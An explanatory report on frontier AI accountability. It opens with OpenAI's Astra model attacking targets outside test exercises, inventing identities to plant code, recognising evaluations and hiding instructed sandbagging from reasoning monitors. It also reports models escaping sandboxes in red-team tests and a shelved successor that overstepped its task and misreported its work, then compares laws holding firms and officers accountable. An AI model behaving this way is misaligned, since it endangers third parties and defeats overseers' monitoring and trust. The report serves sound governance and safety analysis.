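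This is a clear improvement, but the test covered only two planted services. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to emphasise that finding no failures in such tests did not prove Astra would be reliable elsewhere. In another test, Astra still tried to bypass 19 percent of the barriers. It also received about one serious flag per 1,600 simulated coding tasks, or about 630 per million.

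The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Astra before release, simulated difficult hacking exercises in which somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 simulations, or 12 percent. It sometimes invented identities to win the trust of software developers and get malicious code into their projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in only 2 of 500 simulations. It therefore seems much better at obeying a stated limit than at inferring one.

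Astra often identified these environments as possible simulations, and the institute could not tell how much this affected the model's behaviour. Apollo Research had the same problem during its three days of testing. At the highest reasoning effort, Astra's output showed that it recognised the test in about half of Apollo's samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

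#### A model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI also relied on monitors that read a model's written reasoning and watch its actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra tends to write shorter and less revealing reasoning, and can do more without writing any. The UK institute estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while Sol could solve only those that take a person under 4 minutes.

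In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught less than 11 percent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

That admission also affects OpenAI's decisions about biology and AI research. In the same system card, OpenAI placed Astra below its Critical threshold for biology and below its High threshold for AI research, largely because of scores that a sandbagging model could lower. OpenAI did not find that Astra had sandbagged these evaluations, and in the experiment the model hid its sandbagging only when instructed to. But the experiment means that OpenAI could not rely on its monitors to detect such sandbagging.

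The problem remained when a monitor also had access to Astra's actions. On the test of dangerous knowledge, the first layer of OpenAI's production system caught almost none of the deliberate errors, even with the full record of Astra's work. Attacks were easier to detect. In one experiment, a monitor with the full record caught every successful attack on the planted target. In another, however, the production system sometimes did not give a sabotage attempt high enough priority to alert the security team. In the public version, monitoring runs alongside the model's work, so harm can occur before the system intervenes.

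OpenAI's main reason for releasing the model anyway was that Astra was better aligned than Sol and so less likely to misbehave. It added that it would not accept a further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment. It did not publish the limit, so outsiders cannot tell whether a later model has passed it.

### Who approved the release

OpenAI explains in one sentence of the system card that an internal Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and "OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI thus appears to have followed its framework, under which the group advises and the chief executive or a designee decides. But it did not say who decided or reproduce the group's recommendation, so readers cannot tell whether the group was unanimous, asked for more tests or wanted a narrower release.

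OpenAI did not report what the board's Safety and Security Committee thought of the release, though the committee could have halted it. In the August announcements and the post of 1 September, the company used "we" for every decision, including those to restrict work on Astra and to restart the large run. Sam Altman was answerable for all of them as chief executive, but these documents do not show which ones he made personally.

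### A second pause and a shelved model

On 20 September, 17 days after the release, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's November account of how it manages risk.

OpenAI had designed the August controls to prevent this kind of breach by ensuring that a single compromised system would not be enough to give a model unauthorised internet access. It restarted its large run once the new requirements were in place, and the breach about three weeks later suggests that its confidence in its containment was premature.

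OpenAI then tested that containment more aggressively by using its strongest models to attack the boundaries around its training systems, according to its October publication *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. These tests are better evidence of caution than the August list of requirements because they show that the company looked for failures and found them.

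On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reported that the launch had been expected in October, in ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product, Codex.

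Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, told the Wall Street Journal that the model fell short of the company's standards. Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that it did worse than its predecessor at staying within the limits of its task and at reporting honestly what it had done. These qualities had mattered most in OpenAI's case for releasing GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could not have made the same case for a successor that was just as hard to monitor but less well aligned.

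The framework did not clearly require OpenAI to shelve the model. The framework has no capability threshold for dishonesty or for exceeding instructions, though it does require safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI releases a Critical model. The decision therefore depended on alignment standards that the company set and applied itself.

Jain is the only person publicly associated with the reasons for the decision, but that does not show that Jain made it. Jain may have been the chief executive's designee, one of several advisers or only the person who spoke to the press. OpenAI did not publish the Safety Advisory Group's advice or the board committee's view on this decision.

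### GPT-6.2 Astra and the UK institute's test

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the gap left by GPT-6.1 lasted only weeks. OpenAI also rated this model Critical in cybersecurity, and it said in November that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported further tests of both public Astra models in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both models did original security research and took over the network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In April, a model beating the institute's small, weakly defended network was still news.

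The institute considers this support for OpenAI's Critical rating of both models. It also helps answer the doubt that Irregular's results raised about hardened targets. But the conditions favoured the attacker. Nobody was defending the network while the models worked, and a setup error gave them more initial access than the institute intended. The institute also switched off the models' safeguards, so the test shows what the models can do, but not whether an ordinary customer could get them to do it.

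### Restraint or self-approval

The strongest evidence that the framework restrained OpenAI comes from 7 August, when the company stopped some work on Astra after only a few days of worrying results, without waiting for proof. This delayed parts of the model's development and release, and later demand for Astra suggests that the delay was expensive. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September, heavy use of Astra had strained OpenAI's computing capacity so much that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan.

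However, the capability threshold explains only part of OpenAI's restraint that year. The two-week training pause and the September pause both followed security failures, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 because of its behaviour in alignment tests. A company without capability thresholds might have taken the same three steps. Siddiqui reported that Altman had used a staff meeting to raise the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. This suggests Altman saw a case for more restraint than OpenAI was willing to exercise alone.

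The critical view is that OpenAI judged its own safeguards sufficient and released the model two days later. The two-day gap is slightly misleading, because staff had been working on the safeguards for weeks and OpenAI did not disclose when it reached its internal decision. But it does show how little time outsiders had to object, and most of the evidence came out only in the system card on the day of the release. A few organisations had tested Astra earlier, but none had a vote, and the UK institute ran out of time to complete some of its monitoring tests.

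OpenAI's judgement of Astra's capability deserves more trust than its judgement of the safeguards. The Critical rating created extra work for the company, and the UK institute later supported that rating. No outside body has confirmed OpenAI's finding that the safeguards were sufficient, which allowed the company to start selling the model.

The standard made that finding hard to check. For its biology tests, OpenAI published scores that would suggest a model had crossed a threshold, but it gave no minimum for the share of jailbreaks that Astra had to refuse or the share of sabotage attempts that its monitors had to catch. If it had published those minimums on 7 August, outsiders could have compared them with the results on 3 September.

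## What the law requires of companies and of individual officers

OpenAI could release Astra based on its own finding that the safeguards were sufficient, because no law required an outside body to agree first. California and the EU now require the largest developers to manage severe risks and document how they do it, and New York will from January 2027. The penalties in these laws fall on companies. UK banking law and EU medicines law can also hold a named person responsible for a particular decision.

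### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. The AGORA database of AI laws reproduces its text (*California SB 53*, 2025). The Act defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. Most of the Act's duties fall on "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

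The law concerns catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

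California's threshold for catastrophic risk is much lower than OpenAI's for severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. A model that could help someone kill 200 people might fall short of OpenAI's definition and still pose a catastrophic risk under California law.

The law also limits one common argument about marginal risk. A developer can disregard information that the public could easily find in a source other than a foundation model, but it cannot excuse its model's weapons advice by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives the same advice.

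#### The duty to publish and follow a framework

A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten matters. These include cybersecurity, third-party assessments, the risks of internal use, and how the developer reviews its safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company.

The developer must describe how it defines and assesses thresholds, the levels at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The state does not set or approve them. The developer must also describe its "internal governance practices to ensure implementation". It does not have to name an accountable officer, and a committee with no clear leader could satisfy the wording.

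The duty to comply is the law's most important addition to the voluntary system, because it lets the state penalise a company for breaking its own rules. It also gives companies a reason to write vague rules, because a company can more easily argue that it kept a promise to take "appropriate" measures than a promise to halt development at a certain test score. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep separate documents for legal compliance, so a prosecutor may first have to establish whether a broken promise was part of the framework the law covers.

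Companies can still rewrite their frameworks, but they must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. Before or when they deploy a new model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Publication on the day of release is enough, so the timing of OpenAI's Astra system card would have met this requirement.

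Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.

#### Incidents and false statements

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Without an injury or a catastrophe, a model's misbehaviour counts only if the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could therefore argue that its agents' attack on Hugging Face was not reportable.

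Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so an executive's sincere belief would not exempt an unreasonable claim.

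#### Whistleblowers

The strongest protection covers employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power over the matter. The listed recipients do not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR.

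An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. This helps the employee considerably, since companies can usually find another reason to dismiss someone.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for complaints, send monthly updates to the person who complained, and share complaints with officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director accused in a complaint does not receive it. Anthropic and OpenAI have similar voluntary channels, but a court can enforce the one the law requires.

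#### Penalties

A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers or provide for fining an executive who approved a release that breached the framework.

A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and 0.005 percent for one that takes in $20 billion. Fines for several violations could add up, and a company found to have been dishonest could lose customers, but the fine itself is small compared with the value of releasing a leading model a week earlier.

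California's legislators had considered stronger measures. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required senior personnel to take responsibility for compliance and a senior officer to sign a compliance statement. Under an early version, a false statement would have been perjury, but legislators replaced that with civil penalties after industry objections. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that SB 53 also lost liability provisions after lobbying by technology companies.

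#### Enforcement so far

California does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53. It has investigated OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and served it with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company on 16 November.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 "Does" as defendants. The Does are placeholders that let the state add defendants later. These could include individuals, but the complaint names no officer. The title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

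California may have chosen to sue under older laws because they let a court order a company to change what it does as well as pay money, while SB 53's penalty clause provides only for money. The state wants monetary damages and an order forcing OpenAI to stop risky activities with its models (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

The state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. If the state proves its claims, only the companies will have to pay, not the executives who approved the testing.

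### New York, Illinois and federal law

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required a developer's safety protocol to "designate senior personnel responsible for ensuring compliance", according to the National Law Review's summary. California's law has no such requirement.

This requirement probably did not survive. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers bring it closer to SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Lawmakers then replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, and California's law requires only governance practices. Lawmakers also kept several of New York's own provisions, so it is not certain that the requirement was removed. Even the original clause would only have required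 the company to name someone, without creating a penalty for that person.

Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also changed the definition of a large developer to depend on revenue instead of computing power. The developer is liable for penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

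A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act and share enforcement with the state's attorney general. The department already requires the highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer of each bank it regulates to sign an annual statement on cybersecurity compliance. Its staff therefore have experience with personal sign-offs, though the Act does not appear to require them.

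Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by mid-November 2026, so no federal statute displaced these state laws. Congress could still override SB 53, which does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot itself repeal a state law.

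Under federal securities law, when a company offers shares to the public, the officers and directors who sign its registration statement can be personally liable for material misstatements in it. Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its automated-research threshold, so its statements about thresholds are now partly statements to investors. But these rules protect people who buy shares, so an executive who tells investors the truth about a reckless release has not broken them.

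### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk to test them, assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

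One commitment in that chapter deals with who is responsible for systemic risk inside the company. It divides the work into four roles and describes an allocation that the EU will presume to be adequate:

- **Oversight** means supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk. It goes to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** means managing the risk and the response to serious incidents. It goes to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product, who then assign parts of it to the managers below them.
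- **Support and monitoring** means helping the owners and checking on them. It goes to at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also be in charge of research or product development.
- **Assurance** means telling the board, or another independent body, whether the whole system works. It goes to someone such as a head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate.

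This allocation is close to the three lines of defense that Schuett proposed for AI developers, with the board above them, and is more exact than anything in SB 53 about conflicts of interest. Jared Kaplan, whom Anthropic named Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, was also its chief science officer. Under the allocation, Kaplan could own the risk, but a different executive would have to monitor it.

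Signatories also promise to give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power, and to set incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. Incentives matter because a chief risk officer whose bonus depends on launch dates is not independent in practice.

The commitment has gaps. The EU presumes that the allocation above is adequate, but a company can choose a different one that suits its structure. Several executives can share ownership, which brings back the problem of many hands. None of the four people automatically has the power to stop a release.

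#### Enforcement powers since August 2026

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these parts of the AI Act on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be

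0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

That is several hundred times the maximum for a single violation in California. The Code is voluntary, so a signatory that ignores the commitment on responsibility does not automatically break the AI Act. The signatory would have to show that it met its legal duties in some other way, and the Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

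The provider pays the fine. For OpenAI's most capable models in the EU, the provider is an Irish company. Neither the AI Act nor the Code lets the Commission fine the head of research who was responsible for the risk or the chief risk officer who failed to notice it. Their employer could choose to dismiss them or cut their pay.

### Personal duties in UK banking

Britain introduced its Senior Managers Regime in 2016, after a parliamentary commission on the financial crisis found that top bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The regime gives regulators a way to connect a company's failure to a person:

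1. A regulator approves each senior manager before he or she takes up the post.
2. The firm gives the regulator a statement of responsibilities for each of them, which sets out what that person is in charge of. Banks also keep a map of all these responsibilities, so that gaps are visible.
3. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can look up who was responsible for that part of the business at the time.
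4. To penalise that manager, the regulator must show that he or she did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

The original plan would have required managers to prove that they had acted reasonably, but Parliament moved the burden of proof to the regulator before that rule took effect. A manager therefore has a defence if a careful decision turns out badly, but not if they never asked the obvious questions.

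#### The TSB case

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved about 5.2 million customers to a new computer system. The data transferred successfully, but the system failed, and many customers could not use their accounts properly. Some problems lasted until December. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022.

In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of Britain's two main financial regulators, also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 after a 30 percent discount for settling. Abarca had been responsible for the bank's arrangements with the company that built and ran the new system. The regulator found that he had relied on the company's assurances that it was ready without doing enough to check them.

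The finding applies easily to AI. An executive who accepts a test report without asking how hard the testers tried to elicit the dangerous ability is in much the same position. The regulator needed to know whose job it was to check the supplier and what a competent person in that job would have done, but it did not need a precise standard for a safe migration.

The consequences for individual officers can also be slow and small. Abarca's fine came five years after the failure and was about 0.17 percent of the bank's fine. He was the only executive the regulators publicly fined over the migration, although the chief executive and the board were involved in the decision to go ahead.

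The fine may not be the main deterrent. Suppose a manager sees a 5 percent chance that a regulator will prove a case. A fine of £80,000 then has an expected cost of only £4,000. If a proven case would also end a career worth another £2 million, the expected cost is

0.05 × (£80,000 + £2,000,000) = £104,000

A regulator that controls who may hold senior posts can make a much stronger threat than one that can only impose modest fines. No regulator has this power over frontier AI developers, because their executives don't need a regulator's approval to run them.

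#### Whether the regime changed behaviour

When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95 percent of the firms it surveyed said it was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. This is weak evidence, because the firms were answering their own regulator. There is also no good comparison group, because the rules applied to every bank at once, and other reforms came in the same years.

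The statements may have changed behaviour without many penalties. A manager who has signed a description of the job knows in advance which failures they will answer for, and so has a reason to ask for evidence and refuse vague assurances.

Few cases have tested the regime. The best-known earlier fine, in 2018, was against Jes Staley, who had tried to identify a whistleblower and who kept his job as chief executive of Barclays. Managers protect themselves by keeping records of every meeting and query. Some of this paperwork improves decisions by making people write down their reasons, but much of it serves mainly to prove later that they took reasonable steps. In 2025 the government proposed reforms intended to halve the regime's burden on firms.

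Ten years after the regime began, managers in a heavily regulated industry still did not know exactly what reasonable steps meant for AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026) describes how the committee examined AI in finance in January 2026. According to MoneyAge's *Treasury Committee warns current approach to AI risks ‘serious harm’*, the committee wanted the Financial Conduct Authority, the other main regulator, to publish practical guidance by the end of the year. The guidance would be meant partly to clarify who in a firm answers for harm that AI causes.

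### The Qualified Person in EU medicines law

Every licensed manufacturer of medicines in the EU must have at least one Qualified Person, a scientist with a relevant degree and practical experience of quality testing. Before a batch goes on sale, this person must certify in a register that the manufacturer made and checked it in line with the law and the medicine's marketing authorisation. The company keeps the register available to inspectors for at least five years.

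The duty is hard to evade because a manufacturer cannot lawfully release a batch until a Qualified Person has certified it, so anyone who wants to ship a doubtful batch has to persuade that person to sign for it. A bank, by contrast, can do business for years before anyone asks whether a manager took reasonable steps. National authorities enforce the duty through administrative measures or professional discipline, and can suspend a Qualified Person once proceedings begin.

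Nobody can easily measure how much the Qualified Person role improves safety. It dates from the 1970s and applies throughout the EU alongside inspections, laboratory tests and licensing, so researchers cannot compare similar manufacturers with and without it. There is also little public record of action against individual Qualified Persons, which could mean they do their work well or that authorities prefer to act against the company.

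The role's main weakness is that a Qualified Person can check conscientiously that a batch meets its specification and still release a dangerous product, because somebody else wrote the specification and may have missed the danger. A recall in 2018 exposed this weakness. A Chinese manufacturer of valsartan, a drug for high blood pressure, had changed its process in 2012, and the new process could produce a probable human carcinogen. The standard tests did not cover that substance, so medicines made with the contaminated ingredient passed them for years.

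The role can also be reduced to paperwork, because modern supply chains cross many countries and the person who signs has to rely on records and audits from people they may never meet.

### What could work while AI safety standards are unsettled

| Law | Who must act | Who can face a penalty | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Developer follows its own framework | Large developer | $1 million per violation |
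| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developer follows its own framework | Large developer | $3 million for a repeated violation |
| EU, AI Act | Provider assesses and reduces systemic risk | Provider | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| UK, Senior Managers Regime | Named manager takes reasonable steps | Manager and firm | Unlimited fine; ban from the industry |
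| EU, medicines law | Named scientist certifies each batch | Scientist and manufacturer | Varies by country; includes suspension |

The statement of responsibilities would be the easiest feature to copy, because it requires no agreement about how dangerous a model is. A developer could send a regulator a page naming who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, who judges the safeguards, who can stop internal use and who takes over when that person is away. OpenAI's page would show whether the chief executive had designated someone else to decide on a particular model. Google DeepMind would have to name the people behind its "appropriate governance function".

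A duty to take reasonable steps could also work early, because courts and regulators could make it more demanding as the industry learned which tests and safeguards work. At first it might cover only basic failures, such as skipping a test that the framework requires or withholding a colleague's objection from the board. But managers would have little guidance in the first years. The regulator would also need staff who could tell a reasonable evaluation from a poor one, and such people are scarce and well paid at AI companies.

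The Qualified Person's certificate is harder to apply to AI. A batch of tablets should match an approved recipe, but each new AI model differs from every earlier one and has no agreed specification. If the law required an executive to certify that a model was "safe", the signature would give the public more confidence than the evidence supports.

The executive could instead certify facts that do not depend on a settled standard. Before a release, the certificate might state which version of the framework applied, which tests the staff ran or left out, which results they had said beforehand would change their minds, and which objections remained unresolved. The company could not release the model without a certificate, and it would be fairly easy to prove that a certificate was false. Because the risk often begins before release, the law would also need to require a certificate before extensive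 internal use.

Such a certificate would show who made the decision and what evidence they relied on, information OpenAI did not disclose for Astra. It would not stop an honest executive from making a bad judgement.

### Proposals before legislators

#### United States

The FRONTIER Act, a bill with sponsors from both parties, went to committees of the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 and had gone no further, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Under the definitions in *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, licensed outside organisations would assess whether the largest developers' frameworks, governance and risk monitoring were adequate. That would be a large change from SB 53, under which a developer describes how it uses third parties but chooses them itself.

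The bill would also let the government restrict a model in an emergency. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify its order. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, puts the civil penalty for disobeying an order at up to $10 million per violation per day. Wilful violations would be crimes, so an executive could perhaps be prosecuted for defying an order, but not for a poor threshold determination. In return, states could not impose new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk.

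Senators have discussed another approach, in which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, Reuters reported in September in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. British bank managers are also held to a "reasonable steps" test, but the draft would place the duty on the company.

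Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want the developers and operators of AI agents that hack other systems to face criminal and civil liability, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). This liability would apply after an attack such as the one on Hugging Face. It would do less before anyone has misused a model, which is when most threshold determinations take place.

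California may tighten its own rules before Congress acts. Attorney General Bonta and a state senator have introduced a bill to slow AI development and better manage its risks, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). A congressional ban on new state obligations could block such a bill if the ban passed first.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the approach behind SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment. They argue that AI changes so fast that detailed rules may soon be wrong, but that waiting for certainty could leave the public unprotected. They conclude that the state should let companies design their own safeguards, require them to disclose the evidence, and check their claims. The report recommends that California build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it hears about serious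 incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

This is a reasonable case for flexible technical rules, but it does not settle whether a person should be accountable for following them. A law can let the company set thresholds and still require it to name who applies them. Since working on the report, one of its writers has moved to Anthropic, another to the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser to OpenAI. Their expertise is valuable, but their moves show that companies and regulators recruit from the same small pool.

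#### United Kingdom

The UK has no law specifically on frontier AI safety. Its AI Security Institute relies on developers' cooperation to test models and cannot demand access or stop a release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in this arrangement, including the government's lack of statutory access to models, independent verification of safety claims, mandatory incident reports and the power to halt deployment.

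The committee wants a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. It also argues that government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society accepts. Companies now decide alone whether their residual risk is acceptable, and the proposal would take part of that decision away from them. The committee lists weak liability and weak whistleblower protection among the gaps. It does not list the lack of a named accountable officer, although the country has ten years of experience with such officers in banking.

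Another parliamentary committee had complained in September that developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) places responsibility with those best able to prevent harm. Within a company, the same principle places responsibility more on the executive who can stop a model than on the tester who can only report on it.

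### Objections to personal liability

Tsetis (2026) argues in *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* that the law should punish AI executives, and not only their companies, if they knowingly endanger people. Requiring knowledge protects executives who make honest mistakes, but it also gives executives a reason not to investigate the dangers. An executive who never orders a difficult test can later say that nobody knew what the model could do. A duty to take reasonable steps handles this problem better, because failing to investigate can itself be a breach.

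Personal liability could also tempt executives to decide that a model has not crossed a threshold, if crossing it would increase their legal exposure. Karnofsky made a similar argument about Anthropic's old promise to pause. Legislators could reduce the temptation by punishing concealment and skipped procedures more heavily than mistaken judgements, and by protecting executives who declare a crossing early. The good-faith exemption in SB 53 already applies this idea to companies.

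Most of an executive's incentives currently favour release, so some pressure towards caution from liability would correct an existing bias. Some critics would expect liability to make executives too cautious, because the person who signs would bear much of the blame for a disaster but receive little of the benefit from a useful model. That person might refuse releases that would do more good than harm, and able people might decline the job. These are real drawbacks, particularly when a new model has better safeguards than the one it would replace.

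The effect of a personal penalty would depend on who pays it. A company can promise to cover its executives' legal costs or buy insurance for them, which turns the penalty into a corporate expense. The Financial Conduct Authority forbids firms to pay the fines it imposes on their employees. An AI law without such a rule might have little effect on founders, who are rich enough to ignore most fines anyway. A ban from senior posts would be harder to pass on to the company.

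The objection that companies would appoint a scapegoat should influence the design of a law more than any other. A firm could name a head of safety who cannot refuse a release as its accountable officer, and the law would then punish that person for the chief executive's decision. To prevent this, the law would have to place the duty on whoever has the final say. At OpenAI that is the chief executive or a designee, so the duty could not fall on a member of the Safety Advisory Group instead.

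## Whether accountability has worked in practice

No AI safety law in force punishes an executive for a bad decision about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, so executives answer mainly to their boards, their staff and the public. These groups have imposed few visible penalties since 2023, though public criticism has sometimes led a company to change course.

### Anthropic's changes to its own rules

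Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) propose changes to the policy they apply, subject to the board's approval. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), if the wording was unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow either officer's judgement and try to clarify the text in the next update.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025 and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which protects model weights from theft. The standard had explicitly excluded only theft by "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now excluded theft by any insider who had standing access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it was activating the standard for Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With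 Rigorous Safety Rules*).

One reason Anthropic gave was that jailbreaks mattered more than theft in its weapons scenario. It also said that few employees could steal a model, so excluding them hardly affected the risk. For models able to do a junior researcher's job, it thought the main danger was sabotage by the AI inside the company.

Critics doubted that the change was small, because Anthropic did not disclose how many employees had such access. Criminal hackers, whom the standard still covered, often break in by taking over an employee's account, so weak protection against insiders can also mean weak protection against outsiders. Critics also thought Anthropic understated the importance of theft for research models, since a careless rival could use a stolen model to speed up its own work.

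The timing also raised the suspicion that Anthropic had changed the standard because it could not meet the old one. There are innocent explanations. Anthropic may have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too costly to keep, or a late security review may have found a gap that the company closed while revising the text. Its policy also let the chief executive and the RSO approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, so falling short would not have forced Anthropic to change the standard.

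Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls when it activated the standard, including a requirement that two people authorise access to the weights. That requirement protects against a lone insider, and the company said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. But outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic complied with the old standard in the days before the change, and the company did not explain the timing of the change.

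Anthropic had relaxed or removed other rules in the two previous versions. The table gives its own reasons.

| Version | What changed | Anthropic's reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0, October 2024 | The interval between full assessments rose from three months of improvements to a model to six | The shorter interval made teams put frequent tests ahead of better ones |
| 2.0, October 2024 | General requirements replaced a sixfold safety buffer and a rule to spend 1 percent of compute on elicitation | Specific methods could become outdated |
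| 2.0, October 2024 | A model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help no longer triggered stronger safeguards automatically | At the level first considered, this ability did not need ASL-3 protections |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level before it developed models at the current one | Dangerous capabilities do not come in neat levels |

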